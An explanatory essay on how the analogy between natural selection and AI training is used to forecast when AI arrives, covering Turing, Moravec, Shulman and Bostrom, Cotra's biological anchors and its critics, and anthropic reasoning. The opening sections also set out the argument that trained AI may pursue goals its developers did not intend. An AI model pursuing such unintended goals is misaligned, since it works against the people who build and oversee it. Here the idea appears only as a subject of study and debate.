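# The evolution analogy in beliefs about when AI will arrive and whether its goals will be wrong

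## What does the analogy between evolution and AI compare?

The evolution analogy compares natural selection, which produced human minds, with the processes by which people produce artificial intelligence (AI). It rests on two facts. First, natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or a plan. Second, humans mostly do not aim to pass on their genes, although natural selection favored those of their ancestors who succeeded in passing them on. The standard example is contraception, which people knowingly use to avoid having children, and few feel that they are acting against a goal of their own.

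Some writers on AI argue that since evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too, perhaps soon. Others note that humans use contraception even though evolution selected them for reproducing, and they expect powerful AI systems to likewise end up with goals nobody meant to give them. Many people believe both conclusions, but the arguments are separate, and comparing them requires some terms from biology and computing.

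### Natural selection and inclusive fitness

Natural selection can start once organisms reproduce, their offspring inherit their design, and random changes (mutations) occasionally alter that design. Most mutations that matter do harm. A few make a design better at getting itself reproduced, and those grow more common over the generations because their carriers leave more descendants. *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992), a founding text of evolutionary psychology, the study of the mind as a product of evolution, sets out this logic. It compares the outcome to the work of an engineer who cannot see ahead and adds one element after another, each useful under the conditions of its own time. Chance can also spread a mutation through a species, but it does not assemble complicated working parts such as an eye.

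A gene can reach the next generation by helping its carrier have offspring, or by helping the carrier's relatives have them, since relatives are more likely than strangers to carry the same gene. Inclusive fitness is an organism's success by both routes together. The biologist William Hamilton expressed this idea mathematically in 1964. By his rule, a gene for helping a relative tends to spread when r × B > C, where C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number the relative gains, and r is how closely the two are related (one half for full siblings). A gene for giving up one offspring so that a full sister can raise three more would therefore tend to spread, because half of three is more than one.

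### Neural networks, gradient descent and the two layers

Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers (the pixels of a picture, say, or a text in coded form) into another through many steps of multiplication and addition. What it does depends on its weights, the numbers it multiplies by. A large network has many billions of them. The weights usually start out random, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts them, rather than a person writing them by hand. Gradient descent repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error, calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce it, and moves each weight a small step that way.

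Each step replaces a weight w by w − η × (∂L/∂w), where L is the measured error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error rises as w rises, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. For example, a toy network might have a single weight, w, which multiplies its input. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, the squared error is (2w − 6)². If w starts at 1, the error is 16 and ∂L/∂w is −16. With η at 0.1, the weight moves to 2.6 and the error falls to 0.64. After a few more steps, w is very close to 3. Real training does this for all the weights at once, and no one specifies at any step what the finished network should want, or whether it should want anything.

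Natural selection and gradient descent both search for a good design by repeated small changes, and each produces something that then runs on its own. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes called the search process the outer algorithm and the thing it finds the inner algorithm. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) In his example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man, the inner algorithm takes the pixels as input and chooses moves, and the outer algorithm edits the inner one so that it plays better.

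| | Evolution | Training a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Outer algorithm | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
| What it changes | The genome | The weights |
| What makes a change last | Higher inclusive fitness | Lower measured error |
| Inner algorithm | The brain | The trained network |

Byrnes drew up this scheme to attack it, and he said the full analogy makes three claims. The first is that an automated search finds the inner algorithm. The second is that the search does the real design work, so people cannot tell how the result functions by looking at it. In many engineering projects, by contrast, an automated search only tunes a few settings in a design that humans understand. The third is that the finished inner algorithm is the intelligent thing and can answer a question without the outer algorithm running, as a person can answer one without waiting for more generations of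 selection. Someone can accept one or two of these claims and reject the rest.

Comparisons of scale usually count FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on a computer. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, such as training a network, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a machine. In 2012 the fastest supercomputer, the Japanese K computer, ran at about 10^16 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a year of continuous work. The most cited figure for evolution, about 10^41 FLOP for all the computation that nervous systems ever did, is about 3 × 10^17 times as large.

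People use the analogy to draw conclusions about AI timelines and misalignment. AI timelines are estimates of when AI will match or exceed humans, or transform the economy. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

### The two arguments

The argument about timelines runs as follows.

1. Natural selection, a search without foresight, produced human intelligence.
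2. If it did, then human-level intelligence is not extremely hard for such a search to find.
3. If a search without foresight can find it, then human engineers can produce it before long, either by designing it or by running a search of their own on fast enough computers.

Therefore engineers will probably produce human-level AI before long.

The argument about misalignment also has three premises.

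1. Natural selection, a search without foresight, produced human intelligence, and it did so by favouring whatever raised inclusive fitness.
2. Humans do not aim at inclusive fitness. They want things such as food, sex and affection, which went along with it in the conditions their ancestors lived in.
3. Training resembles natural selection in the respect that matters here: it favours whatever lowers a measured error, and it does not write a goal into the network directly.

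Therefore an AI system that developers train to human level will probably pursue goals other than the ones they intended.

The two arguments share little beyond their opening premise. The timelines argument doesn't depend on what humans want, so it would be unchanged if every human tried to have as many descendants as possible. The misalignment argument doesn't depend on how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Its observation about human goals would still hold if human intelligence were a fluke that happened on one planet in a billion.

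Each argument moves from evolution to engineering, but in a different way. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated two forms of the timelines argument that earlier writers had run together. The argument from problem difficulty treats evolution only as evidence about the problem. A blind process solved it, so it cannot be too hard, and engineers may solve it in any way they like. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is about repeating the process with programs that copy, mutate and select candidate designs, so it also needs the premise that computers will soon be fast enough. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers had stated the timelines argument as a single conditional, that if evolution can produce human intelligence, then we probably can too, before long. Shulman and Bostrom split that conditional because part of it depends on how good engineers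 are, and evolution provides no evidence about that.

The problem-difficulty form of the argument does not require engineers to imitate evolution. But the third premise of the misalignment argument is that two methods resemble each other, and they have to be alike in how goals arise, whatever else they have in common.

### Where the comparison came from

Alan Turing compared building AI to evolution at the start of the field, in the paper that proposed the imitation game as a test for machines (Turing 1950). He estimated that sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day as he did, would need fifty years to write a program that could pass, if they never threw anything away. He wanted something quicker, and suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. Finding a good child machine would take trial and error, which he likened to evolution.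 The structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection.

Turing hoped that this process would be "more expeditious than evolution". Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can think of a change that might fix it, without waiting for a lucky mutation. He also remarked that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. People who train neural networks today are in much the same position, but Turing drew no conclusion about goals from his remark.

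In Turing's scheme, evolution corresponds only to the search for the child machine, and education is a separate process that comes afterwards. Byrnes prefers a comparison with the same split, in which the genome corresponds to the code that engineers write and a person's learning after birth corresponds to training. In this comparison, the engineers correspond to natural selection.

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), Hans Moravec, then a student at Stanford and later a well-known roboticist, argued from evolution that AI was achievable. If evolution had reached intelligence along several separate lines, he reasoned, then intelligence "need not be so difficult to construct as is sometimes assumed". Octopuses and squid are molluscs, and their large brains and image-forming eyes evolved independently of those of vertebrates. Moravec described a filmed octopus that, after failing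 for a long time, pulled the cork from a sealed bowl to reach the lobster inside. Crows and ravens, whose last common ancestor with humans was a reptile that lived 300 million years ago, do some kinds of learning with brain regions that mammals lack. Birds, bats and insects had likewise shown that flight was possible well before anyone built an aeroplane. Some of his animal evidence was thin, since the octopus stories came from television films, but the octopus brain's independent origin does not depend on them.

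*Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), a reworked version, explicitly states the general principle that if we find some naturally evolved thing, designing an equally good one is not an impossibly difficult task. Moravec also softened the timing, having written in 1976 that the animal examples should give "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". In the 1978 version of that sentence, he predicted success in a time span like that of other technological accomplishments.

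The unsigned *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) was filed seventeen days after the date on the essay, in a computer directory labelled JMC, probably for John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of AI research. The commenter doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, and thought that existing computers might do it if someone programmed them well enough. He also argued that networks of neurons are not necessarily the best design for machines just because all complex animals use them, since "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". This counts against the assumption that engineers must follow evolution's route, but not against Moravec's main claim, because it allows engineers more options than evolution had.

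Moravec calculated that computers were about a million times too slow to match the human nervous system and that the gap could close in a decade, but he later had to push the date back. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) recounts that his forecast moved to about twenty years away at the end of the 1970s and later to around 2030, partly because nobody funded a project on the scale of the Apollo programme and partly because his estimate of the brain's computing power rose from 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. These delays don't weaken the argument from animals, because the dates came from a separate estimate of how much computing a brain does and what that much computing would cost.

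The misalignment argument draws on work by biologists and psychologists who were not writing about AI. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) criticizes researchers who studied behaviour by asking how it maximizes fitness today. It argues that selection under past conditions built an organism's mechanisms, which now produce its behaviour whether or not that behaviour still helps it reproduce. According to Tooby and Cosmides, these researchers mistook a metaphor, the "goal" of evolution, for a goal that organisms themselves have.

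Two years later, in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, they gave the point the wording that writers on AI have repeated since: individual organisms are "adaptation-executers rather than … fitness-maximizers". Their example was a woman who salts her eggs. It is better to ask what mechanism makes humans like salt, and how that mechanism fitted the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, than to ask how the salt increases her fitness. Where the mind does have goals, they are more immediate, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. Tooby and Cosmides added that a goal like "maximize your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system, though they noted that some of their colleagues disagreed. If Tooby and Cosmides are right, the human case may show less about training in general than about how unsuitable fitness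 is as a goal.

Later work, such as the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, applied these ideas from biology to AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brought them to general readers. The analogy is separate from the claim that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection as they copy, vary and compete, although Tooby and Cosmides did observe that Darwin's logic would apply equally to self-reproducing robots.

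People use human evolution as evidence both that AI will soon match us and that it will not have the goals we intended. Critics have found many differences between natural selection and the way people build AI. If those differences are serious, do they weaken both conclusions?

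## How does evolution's success become an estimate of the computing AI needs?

The timelines argument began as a general claim that engineers can match evolution, and later writers used it to estimate how many FLOP AI needs. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave no numbers. His premises are that evolution produced human-level intelligence and that, if it did, people can produce AI before long.

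Chalmers defined his terms generously, counting as AI any system at least as intelligent as an average human and taking "before long" to mean within centuries. He allowed that disasters, a loss of interest or deliberate prevention might stop AI from being built. He supported the second premise by pointing out that people have the intelligence and foresight that evolution lacked, so in principle they should produce human-level intelligence much faster.

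A critic can reply that evolution had supernatural help, relied on processes that are not mechanical, needed enormous luck, or went through a history too complicated to reproduce. Chalmers dealt with most of these replies by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Anyone who believes in divine intervention or extraordinary luck must now reject the first premise, and the second becomes easier to accept. Ruling out luck is a separate problem, because people would find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved no matter how rarely that happens. The added words do not answer the objection that evolution's history is too complicated to reproduce, because such a history could still be mechanical. Answering it requires an estimate of how much work evolution did and how much computing it would take to repeat that work.

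### The premise about engineers

Shulman and Bostrom distinguished two versions of the argument, the argument from problem difficulty and the argument from evolutionary algorithms. Both assume that human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution to produce, which means roughly that a smooth series of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, so evolution produces such brains on most planets with life.

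The argument from problem difficulty then has to assume that if a task was non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom said that evidence of engineers' skill has to come from elsewhere, such as the growth of human problem-solving in general or AI researchers' record of finding new methods, and they did not try to assess that evidence. They also noted that someone confident enough in AI researchers doesn't need the evolutionary evidence, because researchers that good could solve even problems that defeat a blind search. The evolutionary evidence therefore matters most to people who think engineers can probably do what evolution did but doubt that they could do much harder things.

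The argument from evolutionary algorithms replaces this judgement about skill with the question of whether computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, within a human span of time, the selection that produced human intelligence. That question is easier to put into numbers.

### What it would take to rerun evolution

Shulman and Bostrom counted only the evolution since the first nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago. Evolving the chemistry by which cells get their energy may have taken a large part of all earlier and later selection, but an engineer can skip that work by running a computer on mains electricity. They also counted neurons rather than animals, because an evolutionary program has to score every candidate, which is usually the step that takes the most computing. To score a candidate mind, the program would have to let it develop, learn and act.

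Their estimate goes as follows.

- About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, the total is 10^24. Ants and bees have more, but most small insects have only a few thousand, so this is on the high side.
- Adding a factor of ten for small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and the rest gives 10^25 neurons. Humans hardly matter here. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 of them, with fewer than 10^18 neurons in all.
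- Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 FLOP with a very simple model, and 1.2 million with a model that reproduces the cell's electrical behaviour realistically. More detailed models cost 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that. Models that lump many neurons together cost 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one.
- Fitting a billion years into a run of one year multiplies the required speed by 10^9.

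The simple model gives 10^25 × 10^9 × 10^3 = 10^37 FLOP/s, and the most detailed models give about 10^44. Shulman and Bostrom gave the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. But the least demanding model they listed, at about 1 FLOP/s per neuron, gives 10^34, so the bottom of their range looks a thousand times too low on their own inputs.

In the years before 2012, ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. At that rate, a century of progress would raise the record speed from the K computer's 10^16 FLOP/s to about 10^31, the bottom of the range. More machines or longer runs would add only a few more factors of ten.

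However, engineers would not have to copy evolution's waste. Much of natural selection has nothing to do with intelligence, such as the ongoing contest between immune systems and parasites. The same lethal mutations keep recurring. Cleverer animals often need more energy or grow more slowly, and where life is short they have little time to benefit from learning. Selection can also get stuck on a design that no small change improves. A human running an evolutionary program could avoid all of this and give the candidates a series of increasingly difficult intelligence tests instead.

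Shulman and Bostrom could not find a way to estimate how much these improvements would save. They wrote that, for all anyone knew, it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Taking 5 orders off the top of their range leaves 10^39 FLOP/s, which no foreseeable machine would reach, and taking 25 off the bottom leaves 10^6, which home computers passed decades ago. They concluded that the argument might need as many as thirty orders of savings, and without an estimate they fell back on the argument from problem difficulty. The savings measure how much better engineers are than evolution at searching, so the calculation leaves the question of engineers' skill open.

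### Cotra's total

Eight years later, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used brains and evolution to forecast when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) defines TAI as AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when a developer would be able to afford that much. For the first estimate, she compared a training run with biological quantities, which she called anchors.

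One anchor is the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Nuño Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, reproduced her calculation before criticising it. Animals with neurons go back about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds. The tiny worms called nematodes number about 10^21 at any time, and if each performs 10^4 FLOP/s, together they perform 10^25. The world's 7 billion people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, perform about 7 × 10^24, nearly as much. But for most of the past there were few humans or none, while tiny animals were probably about as numerous as they are now, so she let the nematode stand for the average ancestor. The total is then

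10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is a total, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s is the speed of a machine that would finish the computation in a year. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so their range comes to between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP in all. A machine that did Cotra's 10^41 FLOP in a year would have to run at about 3 × 10^33 FLOP/s. The number 10^25 appears in both calculations, but Shulman and Bostrom were counting neurons and Cotra was counting FLOP/s. If simulating each of those neurons needs 1 FLOP/s, a billion years of them comes to 3 × 10^41 FLOP, close to Cotra's figure. At 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, the total is a thousand times larger, so the two estimates agree only if a neuron needs about 1 FLOP/s.

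The anchor assumes that human designs and training methods are about as efficient as natural selection. Cotra did not try to estimate how much waste engineers could avoid. Like the argument from problem difficulty, the anchor depends on a premise about engineers' skill.

### The other anchors

The lifetime anchor is based on the computation one brain does while growing to adulthood. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* starts with 10^15 FLOP/s for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, which comes to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra thought this was much too low. A training run of that size would have cost about $10 million in 2019, and AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, had already used about 10^23 FLOP, so somebody would probably have noticed if so little were enough. Things that people build are also usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. After adjusting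 for both points, her median was 10^28 FLOP.

Three more anchors start from the brain's speed and size, and estimate how much training a neural network of that kind would need. The formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the computation the model uses to process as much material as a person processes in one second (for reading, three or four words). Cotra put it at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of weights, about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses (connections between neurons) in the brain. K × P^α is the number of data points, with K and α taken from studies of how much more data networks need as they grow. H is the length of one data point, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

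She was least sure about H. For a model that answers customers' phone calls, H might be a few seconds and is at most the length of a call. For abilities that natural selection improved through survival and reproduction, it might be years. She split the range into short horizons (from 1 second to 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes), medium horizons (up to a million seconds, or 12 days) and long horizons (up to a billion seconds, or 32 years). In the middle of the medium range, H is about nine hours, so one data point takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The median for medium horizons, 3 × 10^34 FLOP, is then enough for about 10^14 data points.

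The genome anchor uses the same F but assumes that the model needs only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, which is less than a billion. A training process replaces evolution, and it searches over a similarly compact description instead of over genomes. The research institute Epoch AI explains in its guide to Cotra's report that this search would be much more efficient than evolution because it would use gradients. Feedback on how good a genome is arrives slowly, so this anchor makes sense only with long horizons.

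Cotra gave each anchor a weight, which expresses how likely she thought it was to be about right, and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low. Epoch AI lists the medians and weights:

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight | Weight so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 30% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 60% |
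| Long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
| More than any of these | above 10^41 | 10% | 100% |

For the second part of the forecast, she assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, levelling off after a millionfold fall. She also assumed that spending on a single training run would grow to at most 1% of the largest economy's output. These assumptions gave transformative AI a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She gave her median as 2050. The retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says this date "no longer seems plausible" because AI has advanced faster than forecast.

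### What the forecast loses without evolution

Only the evolution and genome anchors assume a search like evolution's, and together they have 20% of the weight. The lifetime anchor and the three horizon anchors depend on what a brain is and does, and most of their values would be the same if brains had come about differently. The long-horizon anchor is a partial exception, since Cotra took long horizons seriously partly because natural selection acted on some human abilities over generations lasting years.

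Treating every anchor as a single point at its median value gives a simplified forecast that shows how much each anchor matters. Half of the weight then lies at or below the medium-horizon value, 3 × 10^34 FLOP, so that is the median of the whole forecast. If the evolution anchor is deleted, its 10% can go to the other rows in proportion to their weights, or entirely to "more than any of these", as it would for someone who thinks rerunning evolution would take far more than 10^41 FLOP.

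| What happens to the weight | Weight at or below 3 × 10^34 | Median FLOP | Weight at or below 10^41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's weights | 60% | 3 × 10^34 | 90% |
| Evolution's 10% shared out | 67% | 3 × 10^34 | 89% |
| Evolution's 10% moved to "more than any" | 60% | 3 × 10^34 | 80% |
| Evolution's and genome's 20% moved to "more than any" | 50% | between 3 × 10^34 and 10^37 | 70% |

Deleting the evolution anchor does not change the median in either case. The real forecast spreads each anchor over many orders of magnitude, so its median would move, but only a little, because the evolution anchor lies far above the middle of the distribution. The change is bigger at the top, where the chance that 10^41 FLOP is enough falls from 90% to 80% (third row). Google's PaLM, a large training run of 2022, used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Even the medium-horizon median is well above that, and 10^41 is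 about 17 orders of magnitude above it.

The evolution anchor is mainly useful as an upper bound on the computation AI needs, and much less useful for estimating when AI will arrive. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* calls it a "soft upper bound", since human methods should be at least as efficient as natural selection.

### Bounding a date

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the whole method in similar terms in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, though he accepted most of the criticisms he had heard. The method treats AI as the product of one giant training run by trial and error, and he thought AI would almost certainly not arrive that way. He expected narrow systems to spread through the economy, bringing in money and data, until some combination of them could automate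 scientific work. The method also treats computing power as the only serious obstacle, but researchers must find data and set up tasks that a system can attempt an enormous number of times. Some tasks might not be learnable by trial and error. However, a breakthrough in algorithms could make the giant runs unnecessary.

A climate model, he wrote, tries to include every major factor that affects temperature and then gives a best guess. Cotra's method leaves out plainly important factors, so it can show which dates would be surprising but not which year is most likely. On her assumptions, by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take a great deal of computation per attempt. By 2100 they could afford as many computations as all animals in history performed. Decades of abundant computing would also give people time and incentive to deal with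 the other obstacles.

From this he judged that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He could sympathise with estimates from 25% to 75% for 2060 and from one in three to 90% for 2100, but not with estimates much outside those ranges.

Karnofsky's 67% estimate for 2100 depends partly on the evolution anchor and is lower than the 78% from Cotra's calculation. The anchor can serve as an upper bound even if nobody builds AI by imitating evolution, because an upper bound only requires a method that would work. The bound fails if the method would not work with the estimated amount of computing, and the decades of effort that Karnofsky counted on do not guarantee that it would. Objections about how much computing the method needs therefore matter more for his argument than for Cotra's median.

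### Is 10^41 FLOP enough?

Sempere thought that literally rerunning evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as humans, but objected that the estimate of 10^41 FLOP covers only the brains. Neurons respond to what an animal sees, touches and eats, so the simulation must also include a world, just as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, needed a simulated board as well as a neural network. Sempere did not know how detailed the world would have to be. The video game *Minecraft* takes about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s to run, while a model of the whole Earth with a realistic atmosphere could be beyond any existing supercomputer.

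How much this matters depends on how many worlds the simulation needs. Running one copy of *Minecraft* for all 10^16 seconds would add 5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is the low end of the range Ahuja and Schmidt give for Sempere's objection, and both it and their high end, at least 4 × 10^29, are negligible next to Cotra's 10^41. But a *Minecraft*-sized world for each of the 10^21 nematodes would bring the total to 5 × 10^48, about fifty million times Cotra's figure. The worlds would take as much computing as the brains if each animal's world needed 10^4 FLOP/s.

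Shulman and Bostrom had discussed the same problem. Evolution took place in the physical world and needed no simulation, but simulating that world down to the molecules would take an infeasible amount of computing. Evolving robots in the real world would avoid the simulation but might take millions of years. They doubted that the best environment for evolving intelligence is one that closely copies nature, and suggested an artificial one that rewards abstract reasoning rather than quick reflexes. This is plausible, but no one has shown how simple such an environment could be.

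Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the computing needed to simulate the environment, but gave up after about twenty hours. They could not tell how the computing required grows as more things in a simulation interact. They also saw that simulating a smaller world with fewer animals would defeat the purpose of the anchor, because the estimate would then rest on speculation about what might be enough rather than on what evolution used.

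Their review of the critics, a draft written during a two-month mentorship, also covers Jennifer Lin. Lin argued that rerunning evolution requires a complex environment, something like bodies to connect simulated brains to it, and a space of possible designs that includes brains like ours and is feasible to search. She expected the environment to take up a significant share of the computing but did not think it would hold AI back, given the state of virtual reality. The computing needed to search the space of designs is harder to estimate. If the space contains no design that could become intelligent, no amount of computing is enough, and 10^41 FLOP is not an upper bound.

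Other critics in the review tried to set an upper limit on the computation needed to simulate the whole Earth. One estimate, for a simulation of every molecule, is 10^60 FLOP. Ege Erdil got 10^45 FLOP by converting the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun into computation at Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics requires for an elementary operation on information. Erdil also argued that observation selection effects could raise the original estimate by up to six orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt thought Landauer's limit far too generous, because living things do not come close to it. Converting energy at the rate of a human brain, they got 6 × 10^40 FLOP, and at the rate of a whole human body, 2 × 10^40. They considered even these estimates high, since most organisms probably process information less efficiently than humans do.

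Their figure is only five times lower than Cotra's, which is a small difference given that the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. An energy budget can also set an upper limit only on the computing that nature did on Earth. A digital computer might need many more operations to imitate a physical process than the process itself performed, if it makes sense to count operations in a river or a storm at all. Ahuja and Schmidt noted that critics of the anchor seldom distinguish the computation that evolution used from the computation that people would need to repeat it.

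Raising the estimate barely changes the median. Moving the evolution anchor to 10^45 or 10^60 has the same effect as shifting its weight to "more than any of these", as in the third row of the table. The upper bound changes much more. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, it falls tenfold in a little over eight years, so four extra orders of magnitude would delay an evolution-sized run by about 33 years on price alone. Cotra expected prices to stop falling after six orders of magnitude, so developers might not be able to afford the run at all this century. Sempere advised people who follow her forecast closely to change their timelines by between 0.1% and 10%, and by more if the evolution anchor is their main reason for expecting AI this century.

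Marius Hobbhahn objected from the opposite direction, arguing that evolutionary algorithms are inefficient and that the evolution anchor therefore deserves a weight of about 3% rather than 10%. Spreading the other 7% across the remaining rows again leaves the median of the simplified forecast unchanged. If he is right, 10^41 FLOP is a worse estimate of what AI will need but a safer upper bound, because engineers have more room to improve on an inefficient process.

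## Does the fact that we evolved show that intelligence is easy to find?

Both forms of the timelines argument assume that human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. The fact that humans exist does not by itself show this, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however hard that was. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

In the talk slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence*, Shulman compared intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins have sonar, so it is probably not absurdly hard to evolve. We would be 100 times as likely to find it on our planet if it arose on every planet with observers as if it arose on only 1% of them. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because every planet with intelligent observers has intelligence, however hard it was to evolve.

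Shulman and Bostrom illustrated the problem with two scenarios. In one, intelligence is not hard to evolve and arises on most planets with life. In the other, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and evolution produces intelligence on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life. In both, every civilization will find that its own ancestors evolved intelligence.

The hard scenario requires an enormous universe, perhaps an infinite one. In a universe with far fewer than 10^1000 planets, intelligence at those odds would almost certainly appear nowhere, so our existence would be strong evidence against the hard scenario. But many cosmologists take infinite universes seriously, so this requirement does not rule the scenario out.

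### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

How much we can learn from our own existence depends on an unsettled question in probability theory. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random sample from all the observers in our reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption adds that, because we exist, we should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist.

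Shulman and Bostrom illustrated the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know this, and then you learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

| | Chance of heads before you see your room number | Chance of heads after you learn that it is 1 to 10 |
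|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| Self-sampling with self-indication | 1/101 | 1/2 |

With self-sampling alone, the number of people doesn't affect the starting odds. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then favours heads by 100 to 1, because everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, and only 1% are if it landed tails. With self-indication, you start out favouring tails by 100 to 1, because tails creates a hundred times as many people, and learning your room number brings the odds back to even.

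The same reasoning applies to planets as to rooms. The easy scenario contains about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us as the hard one, so self-indication multiplies the odds in its favour by about 10^1000. Even if other evidence favoured the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one, the easy one would still be overwhelmingly more probable.

Shulman's slides make self-indication more intuitive with the example of a radio show that tosses a coin, then calls one random number from the directory if it lands heads or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Self-indication treats existing like getting the call. A critic can reply that people who aren't called can notice that their phones didn't ring, whereas nobody can notice that they don't exist.

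Self-indication favors easy evolution only up to a point. If intelligence arose quickly everywhere, few civilizations would find, as we do, that it took 4.5 billion years and that the sky shows no sign of anyone else. Advanced civilizations might also run vast numbers of simulated people with experiences like ours. Once such civilizations are common enough to control most resources, making intelligence more common adds few observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that, under this rule, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but nowhere near as rare as 1 in 10^1000.

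However, anyone who applies the rule and gives even a tiny initial probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in such a world. Shulman and Bostrom thought some people would object to drawing such strong conclusions about the universe from almost no observation.

Self-sampling without self-indication supports a much weaker conclusion. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, every member comes from a place where intelligence evolved, whether that is easy or hard, so the fact that we evolved does not change the odds. Anyone who reasons this way has to look for evidence undistorted by the selection effect.

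### Animals that became intelligent separately

Observers will always find that every trait their existence required evolved at least once among their ancestors, however hard it was to evolve. But their existence does not guarantee that the trait also evolved in another lineage. Convergent evolution, the separate appearance of a similar trait in different lineages, is therefore evidence that the trait is not extremely hard to evolve.

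Moravec had already used octopuses and crows in this way, though without considering the selection effect. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, also use tools. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose last common ancestor with us lived about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can pass the mirror test, which requires an animal to recognise its own reflection.

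Evolution got from something like a worm to complex learning and tool use several times, with the resources of one planet. This is strong evidence against the idea that those steps took extraordinary luck. But it is limited evidence about how hard it was to evolve the worm, or to get from tool use to human intelligence.

All these animals inherited their nervous systems from one early ancestor, and nervous systems evolved only once as far as Shulman and Bostrom knew. That ancestor may also have had some less visible feature that made later intelligence possible. Something similar happened with eyes, which evolved many times with very different structures but all use opsins, a family of light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. An engineer might find it extraordinarily hard to match such a feature without knowing that it mattered. Lucky conditions on Earth could also have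 helped every lineage at once, although Shulman and Bostrom thought luck with geology or meteors was unlikely to correspond to a serious problem in designing AI.

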